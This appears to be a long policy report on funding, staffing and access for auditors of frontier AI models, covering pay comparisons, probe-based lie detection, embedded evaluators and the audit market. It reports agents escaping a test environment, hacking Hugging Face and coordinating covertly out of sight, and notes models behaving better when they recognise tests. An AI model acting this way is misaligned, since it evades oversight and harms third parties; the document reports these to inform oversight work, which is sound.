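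The sensible approach is to use shared results to decide what to investigate, then rerun the tests on which the case depends. Even running the whole Princeton suite on one model with eight repeats would cost about $36,000 in fees, a small expense in a case where the fine could reach €15 million or more. The rerun could also serve as the replication that other governments want.

The regulator still needs people who can run the tests, and joint exercises do not necessarily give them practice. Adan and colleagues found that the leading institutes ran the models in every exercise, while neither Kenya nor Canada had a documented role in running them. The records do not show whether the two countries chose this. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. The EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose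 models, did run hacking tests itself in July 2025.

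## Why do governments lack evaluators?

Shared tools don't help an agency much if it has no staff to run them. Good testing requires machine-learning engineers and sometimes biologists, chemists or hackers who also understand AI models. AI developers want the same people and can pay them more. But pay can't be the whole explanation, because Britain's AISI has hired more than 100 technical staff on salaries that the US government could match.

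### Pay for the same skills

The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advertisement, which closed in September 2026, offered salaries of £65,000 to £145,000 for people to attack the safeguards of frontier models. The salary consists of base pay and a "technical allowance", which at the highest level is £70,395, almost half the salary. The institute also contributes 28.97% of base pay to a pension, but nothing on the allowance, so at the highest level the pension adds only about £21,600, for a total of roughly £167,000.

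Most American civil servants are on the General Schedule, a pay scale capped at $197,200 in 2026. The top British salary is about $195,000 at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The EU AI Office has hired technical specialists as contract staff, who start at roughly €4,000 to €5,000 a month. In late 2024, the European Commission advertised the much more senior post of lead scientific adviser at about €13,500 to €15,000 a month. These salaries are worth more than they seem, because EU staff pay an EU tax instead of national income tax, and many who move from abroad get a 16% allowance.

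Non-profits and AI companies pay more than governments. The non-profit METR advertised technical jobs in 2025 at roughly $250,000 to $450,000. In December 2025, OpenAI offered $555,000 plus shares for a head of preparedness to lead its work on dangerous capabilities.

| Employer | Advertised or maximum pay | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| US government, General Schedule (2026) | Up to $197,200 | Salary with local adjustment; benefits are extra |
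| AISI (2026) | £65,000–£145,000 ($87,000–$195,000) | Base pay and technical allowance; pension is extra |
| EU AI Office, contract specialist | About €4,000–€5,000 a month to start | Basic salary; allowances are extra |
| METR (2025) | About $250,000–$450,000 | Salary |
| OpenAI, head of preparedness (2025) | $555,000 | Salary; shares are extra |

The jobs differ in seniority, but even AISI's top salary is only about a third of OpenAI's figure, before counting the shares. The gap is probably smaller for someone who wants to stay in London, where private AI salaries are generally lower than in San Francisco.

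AISI also pays well by British public-sector standards. The Alan Turing Institute (2026), a national research body, advertised a post on language models at £96,000 to £115,000. Another of its posts, in a unit that belongs to the government's AI security research programme, paid only £45,505 to £51,465.

### What the budgets buy

AISI has a budget of £66 million (about $89 million) a year. Paying 100 technical staff at the top of its scale would cost £16.7 million in salaries and pensions, a quarter of that budget, leaving the rest for other staff, computing and outside research. According to DSIT, its parent department, the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. In October, HM Treasury promised it another £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but did not say over what period.

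The American centre receives $10 million a year. If benefits add a third to salaries, that would pay for 38 people at the General Schedule ceiling, or 13 at salaries of $555,000, with nothing left for computing, offices or travel. Raising salaries without increasing the budget would therefore leave the centre with fewer evaluators, though perhaps better ones.

The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025 and an initial budget of about €46.5 million. Its AI safety unit, which deals with the most capable models, is one of several. The office also promotes AI in industry and research, so neither figure is a good measure of its capacity to test models.

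Smaller countries have even less funding. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, puts funding for Australia's new institute at A$30 million over four years, about a sixteenth of Britain's.

### The American centre in 2026

The US centre lost two directors in the first seven months of 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that an official said Fall's appointment had been interim from the outset. If so, the centre had no long-term leader even while Fall was there. The head of NIST took over as acting director, and Commerce officials expected to name a successor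 within weeks but had not done so by early November.

By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed.

Control of the centre was also shifting. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom the Commerce Secretary had invited six months earlier to help run the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally.

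Critics quoted by ABC News worry that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. But a regulator using the centre's results in a case would have to show that nobody had changed them for political reasons. That is harder when the reports are secret and the reporting line is informal.

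### Obstacles that higher pay would not remove

*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, blames the shortage on burdensome hiring, uncompetitive pay, low prestige and diversity policies. Federal agencies have taken about 100 days on average to fill a post in recent years, and a developer can make an offer much sooner. AISI's hiring process can also be long, with up to six stages, including a technical assessment and a final interview with senior leaders.

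Security rules exclude some candidates whatever the salary. AISI may offer many of its posts to people of any nationality, after basic checks. But IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist* shows that one AISI post on chemical and biological risks required a high level of vetting "largely restricted to UK nationals". Most American civil-service jobs are open only to citizens, which rules out a large share of the AI researchers working in the United States.

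Conflict-of-interest law makes it harder for governments to hire from AI developers. A US federal employee generally can't take part in a matter that affects their financial interests, so a former OpenAI engineer with OpenAI shares would have to sell them or avoid working on OpenAI's models. Selling might mean giving up a large future gain, and the engineer would usually lose any unvested shares just by leaving OpenAI. A waiver would make hiring easier, but the developer could then dispute the evaluator's findings, or the public could doubt a favourable one.

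Access to computing also helps attract evaluators, because they can't do the most interesting work without a budget for long agent runs. AISI says its staff have priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, as well as to models before release.

### Why Britain has recruited better

The British institute began with unusual political support, growing out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has advised the prime minister on AI and previously led governance work at OpenAI. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Job candidates can therefore expect managers who understand the work and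 have access to decision-makers.

That support has survived a change of governing party and two changes of prime minister. In a transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the current prime minister credits Sunak with founding the institute and calls it a "global asset". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives the institute a part in Britain's G20 presidency, including drafting international standards.

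AISI has also changed directors. Beaumont wrote *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) after only a few months as director. The following November, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as directors. AISI's October vacancy list invited interest in the post of research director. But unlike the American centre, AISI kept publishing research and its funding grew. A change of director may do little harm if staff expect the organisation's work to continue.

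Beaumont describes the staff as people who "answered the call", and a sense of mission probably helps recruitment. But developers' safety teams also offer a mission, with better pay. AISI can add direct influence on government and freedom from commercial pressure. It also advertises opportunities to publish, which matter because a researcher who joins an institute that doesn't publish may have little to show a future employer.

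There are also interested candidates. GovAI, a research organisation that trains people for careers in AI policy, says some of its alumni have gone on to work at AISI.

Early access to models was probably not essential for recruiting at first. In May 2024, when AISI was about six months old, a parliamentary committee praised its "impressive and growing" team but expressed major concern that developers were not giving it access to future models, according to Research Professional News. By then the institute had money, a pay exemption and the prime minister's attention. It is hard to tell which mattered most, because all three arrived together and much of the evidence on why people join comes from AISI itself.

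The European Commission, which unlike AISI can fine developers, has to hire on EU pay scales.

### Special pay and temporary staff

The US government could pay some evaluators more without a new law. Its personnel office can approve "critical" salaries of up to $253,100 in 2026, for at most 800 positions across the government. Paying 38 people at that level instead of the normal ceiling would cost the centre about $2.1 million a year before extra benefits, a fifth of its budget. The higher salary would match the lower end of METR's range, but not OpenAI's offer.

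The centre would still need permission to hire enough people. In June, Representative Obernolte proposed removing a cap on how many "critical technical experts" it could employ, then withdrew the amendment, Roll Call reported. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has argued that the centre needs a basis in law and stable funding to attract talent (Beard, 2025, *National security think tank advocates for legislation to support research*). A House Science Committee bill (2026) provides for a study of making the centre an agency within the Commerce Department. A statute would make the centre harder to rename or abolish, though it wouldn't necessarily prevent the White House from interfering in its work.

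Secondments, in which another employer lends its staff, let people work for the government without giving up their careers. An existing American scheme lets agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits for two years, extendable to four, but it doesn't cover commercial companies, which employ most of the people with recent frontier experience. Borrowing from developers would also be awkward, because a Google engineer should not judge Google's model, and asking that engineer to judge Anthropic's would give a competitor a look at it.

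Fixed-term posts are easier to arrange. The US Tech Force, which the government launched in December 2025, offers technologists two-year posts with salaries of about $150,000 to $200,000. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to authorise it and add a reserve of people who could help without leaving their private-sector careers for long.

Slow hiring leaves posts empty more often when evaluators serve short terms. Suppose each evaluator stays for two years, the agency takes 100 days to find a successor, and the successor needs 90 days to learn the job. Each post is then empty or held by someone still learning for 190 days out of every 830, or 23% of the time. A legal case against a developer could easily continue after the evaluator who ran the test has left, so the agency also needs permanent staff who can explain the evidence.

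### Contracting out

A contractor can pay market salaries and hire without civil-service procedures. In 2025, the European Commission put out a tender worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety, including tests for weapons knowledge, hacking, loss of control and other risks. This gives the Commission access to specialists it might never recruit, but its own staff still have to choose them and recognise bad work. Whether there are enough independent contractors depends on the private market for testing.

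Governments could also borrow expertise from each other. The British prime minister has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. A country with only a handful of evaluators might do better to use this help than to build a complete team, as long as it accepts that Britain will set the priorities.

### Charging the industry

Companies already contribute voluntarily to some public AI work. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. A compulsory fee is safer for a testing body than gifts like these, because a company can't withdraw it in response to a bad result.

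American drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products since 1992. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026, and fees cover well over half the cost of drug review. In return, the agency commits to deadlines, now ten months for most standard reviews after an initial filing period. The FDA used the fees to hire hundreds of staff. Congress's audit office found in 2002 that median approval times for standard drugs had fallen from more than 20 months to about 14. It also found that the FDA lost scientists faster than comparable agencies did, so the fees had paid for more posts but had not fixed staff retention.

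Critics say the fees make the FDA too responsive to drug companies, which negotiate the review deadlines with the agency every five years. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, the deadlines are at least as much to blame for these problems as the fees.

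The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. It bills for reviews at a little over $300 an hour, so a longer review costs the applicant more. Reactor developers complain that the NRC is slow and expensive, which suggests that fees don't always make a regulator lenient. However, safety campaigners have also accused it of being too close to the industry.

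Fees have not given the NRC stable staffing or protected it from political pressure. Its workforce shrank from about 4,000 around 2010 to fewer than 3,000 a decade later, as reactors closed and companies cancelled plans for new ones. In 2025, President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners and ordered much faster reviews.

Frontier AI companies could easily afford the amounts involved. If the six companies in the White House accord equally shared the $100 million a year that Obernolte proposed for the American centre, each would pay $16.7 million, about 0.17% of what Anthropic spent in 2025. The bigger problem is that there would be so few payers. Losing one would cut the budget by a sixth, and all six could lobby together.

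A levy based on revenue would be better than a charge for each model released, because an agency that earned money from releases would lose income whenever it stopped one. Legislators could also set the levy themselves, without letting companies negotiate over how quickly the agency finishes its tests. They would still have to let the agency spend the proceeds. The FDA and the NRC can spend only what Congress appropriates. Under the same rule, a levy would not pay for any more evaluators if the centre's appropriation stayed at $10 million.

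## How much access does an auditor need?

An agency that can afford evaluators still depends on the developer for access to anything that isn't public. Letting outsiders query a model costs a developer almost nothing, but letting them read its training records may expose research that took years and billions of dollars.

### What auditors can see

With black-box access, an auditor sees only a model's inputs and outputs, as any customer can. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a set of numbers called activations. An auditor may find in them an answer that the model did not give. An auditor who also has the weights can fine-tune the model so that it no longer refuses requests. Some questions also require access to the company's records and staff.

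| Access | What an auditor can check with it | Main cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What the model does when asked | Very little |
| Probabilities of each word | How strongly the model favoured its answer | Makes the model easier to copy |
| Activations | Whether the model's internal state fits its answer | Engineering time, some design secrets |
| Weights | What the model can do without its refusals | A thief would have the whole model |
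| Training data and records | What the training rewarded | Trade secrets, private data |
| Documents and interviews | Whether staff follow the company's procedures | Staff time, business plans |

Staff time is probably the smallest of these costs. METR held about fifteen interviews during a recent assessment of Anthropic. If each took two hours of an employee's time at $500 an hour, the interviews cost about $15,000.

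Security is a bigger worry, because an auditor's systems may be easier to attack than the developer's. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen an access key for public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss safeguards for outsiders who examine a model's internals remotely. A developer can also require auditors to work in its offices on its computers, but then it may be able to see their tests. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also have secrets to protect, such as private test questions.

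### Trading access for data

The debate about access usually leaves out how much data and computing power the auditor has. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits with different amounts of all three.

Each audit used a probe, a small neural network trained to predict what the auditor wants to know from what the auditor can see. Access, ℓ, starts with the model's final output, then adds its raw scores, then its hidden layers (those between input and output), working back from the output. Data, n, is the number of queries, and compute, p, is the number of adjustable parameters in the probe. P(ℓ, n, p) is the best performance any probe achieved with each combination of the three.

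A level curve joins all the combinations of access and data that give the same performance. If one curve includes both high access with little data and low access with a lot of data, an auditor can make up for less access with more data. If extra access never improves performance, the auditor has no reason to ask for it.

The first audit estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers and measured the average error of the estimated gap. A larger probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap depends only on the model's outputs, so an auditor who can collect enough of them has little need to examine the model's internals.

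In the second audit, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. A real developer might do something similar by sending an auditor's questions to a safer model. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 classifiers and scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

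Probes given only the model's predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of how much data or compute they had. Adding the model's raw scores raised the average by 0.08. Adding the hidden layer closest to the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer closest to the input by 0.05. Together, these gains bring the average to only about 0.7, but that average includes probes trained on a single query per model. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model.

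The third audit looked for lies by four language models with published weights: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. The researchers used existing transcripts in which the models had either answered honestly or followed an instruction to deceive. The hidden layer closest to the output added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when the auditor had 3,000 transcripts.

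| Transcripts | AUROC without hidden layers | AUROC with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

### What is a hidden layer worth?

These results allow a rough estimate of how much access is worth in money. Suppose people label each transcript as honest or a lie, taking 15 minutes per transcript at $150 an hour. Labeling 3,000 transcripts instead of 100 would cost about $109,000 more, and an auditor without access to a hidden layer would still have a slightly worse lie detector than one with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. A regulator should therefore refuse if a developer offers $100,000 in free queries instead of that layer.

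The same offer would be a good one for a fairness audit. Asking ten thousand short questions at two cents each would cost $200, so a regulator would gain little from a long legal fight for access to the model's internals.

The useful access in the lie-detection audit was also quite narrow. Each probe received a layer's activations, averaged over the whole reply and compressed to 256 numbers. A developer could give an auditor those numbers without sharing the weights. The auditor would still have to trust the developer to compute them honestly, which is the same problem as in the second audit.

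The benefit of more access varies between models, however. Probes given only the text of the replies scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Mistral was also the only model where adding deeper layers kept helping and where more data could make up for missing layers. A legal minimum for access based on tests of Gemma might be too low for Mistral.

More seriously, the detectors worked poorly on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind to 0.67 on new kinds. When models lied by changing an answer because the user had stated a harmful intention, the detectors for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More transcripts often made performance on new kinds slightly worse, and so did more access for some kinds. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned details specific to their training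 examples. A regulator can't know in advance how a frontier model will lie, so 0.67 is the more relevant score.

### Small models and frontier audits

The classifiers in the first two audits have five inputs and fewer than 900 adjustable numbers each. The largest probes had more than 200 times as many adjustable numbers. In an audit of a frontier model, the auditor's probe would be tiny compared with the model, so the study is little evidence of how much compute such an audit needs.

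In the study, "compute" also refers only to the size of the probe. It excludes running the audited model, which is the main use of compute in agent tests. The finding that compute adds little to lie detection therefore doesn't conflict with AISI's finding that larger token budgets reveal more hacking ability.

The scores on the level curves are also somewhat inflated, because each is the best of 64 runs on the test data. A real auditor doesn't have the right answers, so they couldn't pick out the best run. But a better method than these probes might do more with the same resources.

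I expect the general pattern to hold for frontier models because it follows from what each audit is meant to measure, but the actual numbers shouldn't go into a regulation. Outputs are enough to measure an average of outputs, but they are poor evidence when the developer may have tampered with them. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise on a language model with a deliberately hidden objective, in which a team with the weights and training data found the objective and a team limited to the public interface did not.

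### Four levels of assurance

A frontier audit usually covers more than one claim. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels for grading the whole audit by how much confidence it justifies.

At level 1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system. At level 2, auditors need more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. They also assess risks across the organisation, which takes more work than testing a model. At levels 3 and 4, which are not yet feasible, auditors would take even less on trust. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

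Depending on the level and scope of the audit, auditors might interview staff and examine model internals, training processes, governance records and how the company allocates computing power. To protect the most sensitive material, a company could show it only to some of the auditors, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or have an AI system summarise it.

A high level of assurance doesn't last, because an update to the model or its software can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to expire when those conditions change. Under this approach, the auditor needs continuing access, including automated monitoring, and a budget for repeat visits.

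### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorized message board, and OpenAI didn't notice at the time, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI then asked outsiders to investigate. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at its offices. Their 91-page report appeared on August 26. According to Goyal and colleagues, who call this the only external investigation, the investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information.

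OpenAI also limited the period the investigators could examine. Fortune gives it as July 7 to 13, while Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives June 26 to July 13. Readers have to rely on OpenAI's own 37-page account for its response in the following days.

The ban on querying the model was probably the most damaging restriction. Logs can show what the agents did and what reasoning they wrote down, but to find out what caused the behaviour, an investigator would want to put the same model in a similar situation, change one instruction at a time and see whether it attacked again. The redactions seem to have mattered less. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

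Money clearly did not limit the investigation. Three people working for six days would cost about $21,000 at the $300,000 a year per person assumed in the example bill. Writing the report must have taken longer, but OpenAI or any of the governments discussed here could have paid for months of work. California's law gave outsiders no extra leverage, because the breach did not meet the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident and OpenAI had no duty to report it.

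### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company host a team of them, and committed Anthropic to hosting one. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. A model may also do harm while only its developer's staff are using it, and the risk depends partly on the developer's monitoring and procedures. Models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better in them, so evaluators want to see a model's internal workings and records of its ordinary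 use. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it hopes to do this work, but the point about timing is hard to dispute.

Anthropic's main argument, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It would rather show the evidence to outsiders and let them publish reasoned conclusions. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that a company can impose stronger security on people working inside it than on remote testers. GovAI recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months.

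Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving a METR team this kind of access. The team's six members use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions but can redact sensitive information.

OpenAI's version is narrower. On November 16, it signed agreements with four assessors (Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), and it chooses what each group sees according to that group's task. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. At $300,000 a year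 each, their time would cost $600,000, well above the $364,000 for the full example bill.

Apollo can publish information from OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be redacted, but it can't ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

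### What METR found, and what readers can check

METR had already been working at Anthropic since August to estimate how fast the company's models were improving and how much of that was due to AI, which no outside test could determine. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or about $159,000 at the same assumed salary. The staff reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR concluded that the models were probably improving at around twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

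The access let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. An official with only the public report could not have made this comparison.

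In a companion review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, which would matter to a regulator enforcing a company's own safety plan.

The public can check much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. That reason is believable, and METR described the important redactions as far as it could. Still, a reader who doubts METR's estimate has to rely on its judgement, because much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

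This illustrates the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), an article on how to make such arrangements useful. An evaluator can see everything and still be unable to show anyone else why a conclusion is right. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly called for expertise and repeatable tests alongside access in comments to TechCrunch. The distinction matters to a regulator because a court would want the evidence as well as the evaluator's opinion.

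As a partial solution, Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. Competitors would learn no more than they do now. The regulator would need secure systems and staff able to understand the report, but far fewer staff than it would need to repeat the assessment.

The developer could still end a voluntary arrangement when a finding became awkward. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. Removing its evaluators would make a company look suspicious, which gives them some protection, but the company could less visibly restrict what they see. The European Commission has legal powers, so it doesn't depend on goodwill in the same way, but it is unclear whether those powers would get its experts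 eleven weeks inside the company and fifteen interviews.

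## Can private auditors live off testing AI developers?

External evaluators now work inside OpenAI and Anthropic, but few of them make a living from testing developers. METR takes no cash from AI companies and relies on donations. Commercial firms do earn money from AI assurance, which means checking that an AI system or its owner meets some standard. But most of their potential customers are ordinary businesses that use AI, because only a handful of companies build frontier models.

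### Two different markets

METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, who doubts that more than a small fraction of them evaluate models. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at RAND. If all 35 earned the salaries METR advertised for technical jobs in 2025, that grant would pay them for eight to fourteen months. Other evaluators include Apollo Research, Transluce (also a non-profit) and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. Some have products that might earn money from a wider set of customers. The site that hosts Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also advertises a monitoring tool, Watcher, and Transluce offers software for analysing what AI agents did.

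Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded a non-profit called AVERI to promote audits of frontier AI. According to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), it had raised $7.5 million by January towards a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff over two years. That is about $464,000 per person per year for an organisation that doesn't plan to carry out any audits, so the $300,000 assumed in the example bill may be too low.

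The market for assuring everyday AI use is much larger. In 2024, Britain's science and technology department estimated that 524 firms in the country sold AI assurance, accounting for about 12,600 jobs, though only 84 firms specialised in it. The sellers include consultancies, accountants and firms that assess computer security.

One of the newer products is AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurer. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a joint offering from AIUC and the American accountants' professional body. It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established examination of how a service company protects its customers' data, and includes new technical tests every quarter. A bank choosing a customer-service agent might well want to know that the agent had passed, but the certificate would provide little evidence about whether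 the underlying model could help someone make a weapon.

No official estimate of the market for testing frontier AI seems to exist, but the earlier figure of $8.7 million a year for checking 24 new models gives a rough idea. Only $5 million of this would pay for staff, about 17 people. If each of the six companies in the White House accord also hosted a team of six evaluators all year, their time would add $10.8 million. The whole market would be worth less than $20 million a year and employ about 53 people, and METR alone already has 35.

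### Who would buy an audit that no law requires?

Business customers have created a voluntary audit market before. No general law requires software companies to get a SOC 2 report, but many do because customers ask for one. The price of a frontier audit shouldn't deter customers. If a developer split the example bill evenly among 1,000 business customers, each would pay $364.

Customers mainly want protection from their own losses, such as leaked data or an agent that deletes files. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims won't be the developer's customers. A customer who cares about such risks has only a few leading developers to choose from, and has little leverage if none of them offers a thorough audit. Customer demand will therefore probably produce many AIUC-1 certificates but few tests of what models know about weapons.

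Insurers could require an audit before covering a developer or a company that relies on its model, though they have a similar blind spot. Brundage told Kahn that insurers were moving quickly, and AIUC has donated to AVERI. For ordinary losses, an audit can save an insurer more than it costs. If a policy pays up to $100 million and a $364,000 audit cuts the yearly chance of a full claim from 1% to 0.5%, the audit saves the insurer an average of $500,000 a year.

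Suppose the same policy covers a developer whose model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and an audit would halve that chance. The audit would prevent an average of $50 million of damage a year. The insurer, which never pays more than $100 million, would save only $50,000 a year and have no reason to insist on the audit. A higher policy limit would help, but no private insurer is likely to cover the whole loss. Insurers may also exclude AI from their policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to approve or reject insurers' requests for such exclusions quickly.

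Investors in frontier companies can easily afford an audit, and they can ask for one before they invest. Kahn adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Shareholders might sue a listed company that had hired no auditor if a hidden safety problem later caused its share price to fall sharply. This gives managers a reason to commission an audit, though perhaps a narrow audit that mainly shows they were careful. But investors profit from early releases and can't lose more than they put in, so they have less reason than the public to want an audit that might delay a model.

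A government can create demand for audits without a new law on AI by refusing to buy unaudited models. Brundage and colleagues recommend this, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. They also want government contracts to require frontier developers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. A large enough buyer could make audits normal across the industry. However, a developer can turn down the contract, and the agency that most needs the model will be tempted to waive the requirement. A purchasing rule would also normally cover only the model that the government buys, so it might not have covered the test agents that broke into Hugging Face.

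The White House accord is the most immediate source of demand, since six companies have until December 31 to hire an external auditor. But as Desai, who runs Schellman, points out, the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter entry rules. Under the current terms, a company that paid for a two-week review of its paperwork could say it had kept its promise, as could one that hosted a large team for a year.

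OpenAI presents its four pilots with outside assessors as meeting its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. One pilot lasts six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. An evaluator can't sensibly hire permanent staff for a project that short.

### Few clients and large risks

Before its first client arrives, an audit firm has to pay for secure computers, tests that no model has seen and people who can run the tests. A firm with 20 employees at $300,000 each would spend $6 million a year on staff. If it charged the example bill's $364,000 for each check, $156,000 would go on model fees, leaving $208,000 for staff. The firm would need 29 checks a year to cover its payroll, but the six companies in the earlier example release only 24 models.

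An auditing firm could charge more. At $1 million per check, eight checks a year would be enough to support the firm, and the higher price would be negligible for a leading developer. But those eight checks might come from only two clients, so losing one could mean dismissing half the staff. The developer that left would lose only a supplier, and no law would require it to find another.

The dismissed evaluators would probably find work quickly, possibly at the developer. Brundage suggests making up for the shortage of auditors with mixed teams from accounting firms, security testers, non-profits and universities. This would widen the pool, but each team would still need someone who knows how to get a frontier model to perform at its full ability.

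Liability may deter private auditors more than the shortage of clients does. Disaster victims who relied on an auditor's report could sue it, as could a developer claiming that a false finding delayed a release or a developer whose secrets leaked. Suppose an auditor charges $1 million, makes a profit of $200,000, and is held responsible by a court for 10% of the losses from a $1 billion disaster. It would owe $100 million. Even a 1 in 500 chance of such a judgment would cancel out the expected profit.

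An auditor can limit its liability to the client by contract, but this doesn't necessarily bind others who are harmed. It can also narrow the audit until it vouches for very little, which makes the report less useful. Or it can stay small and accept the risk of bankruptcy, as a firm with $5 million in assets may do because it couldn't pay $100 million in damages anyway. Victims would then get little, and the threat of a lawsuit would give the firm little reason to be careful. Larger firms have more to lose and may refuse the work or demand much higher fees.

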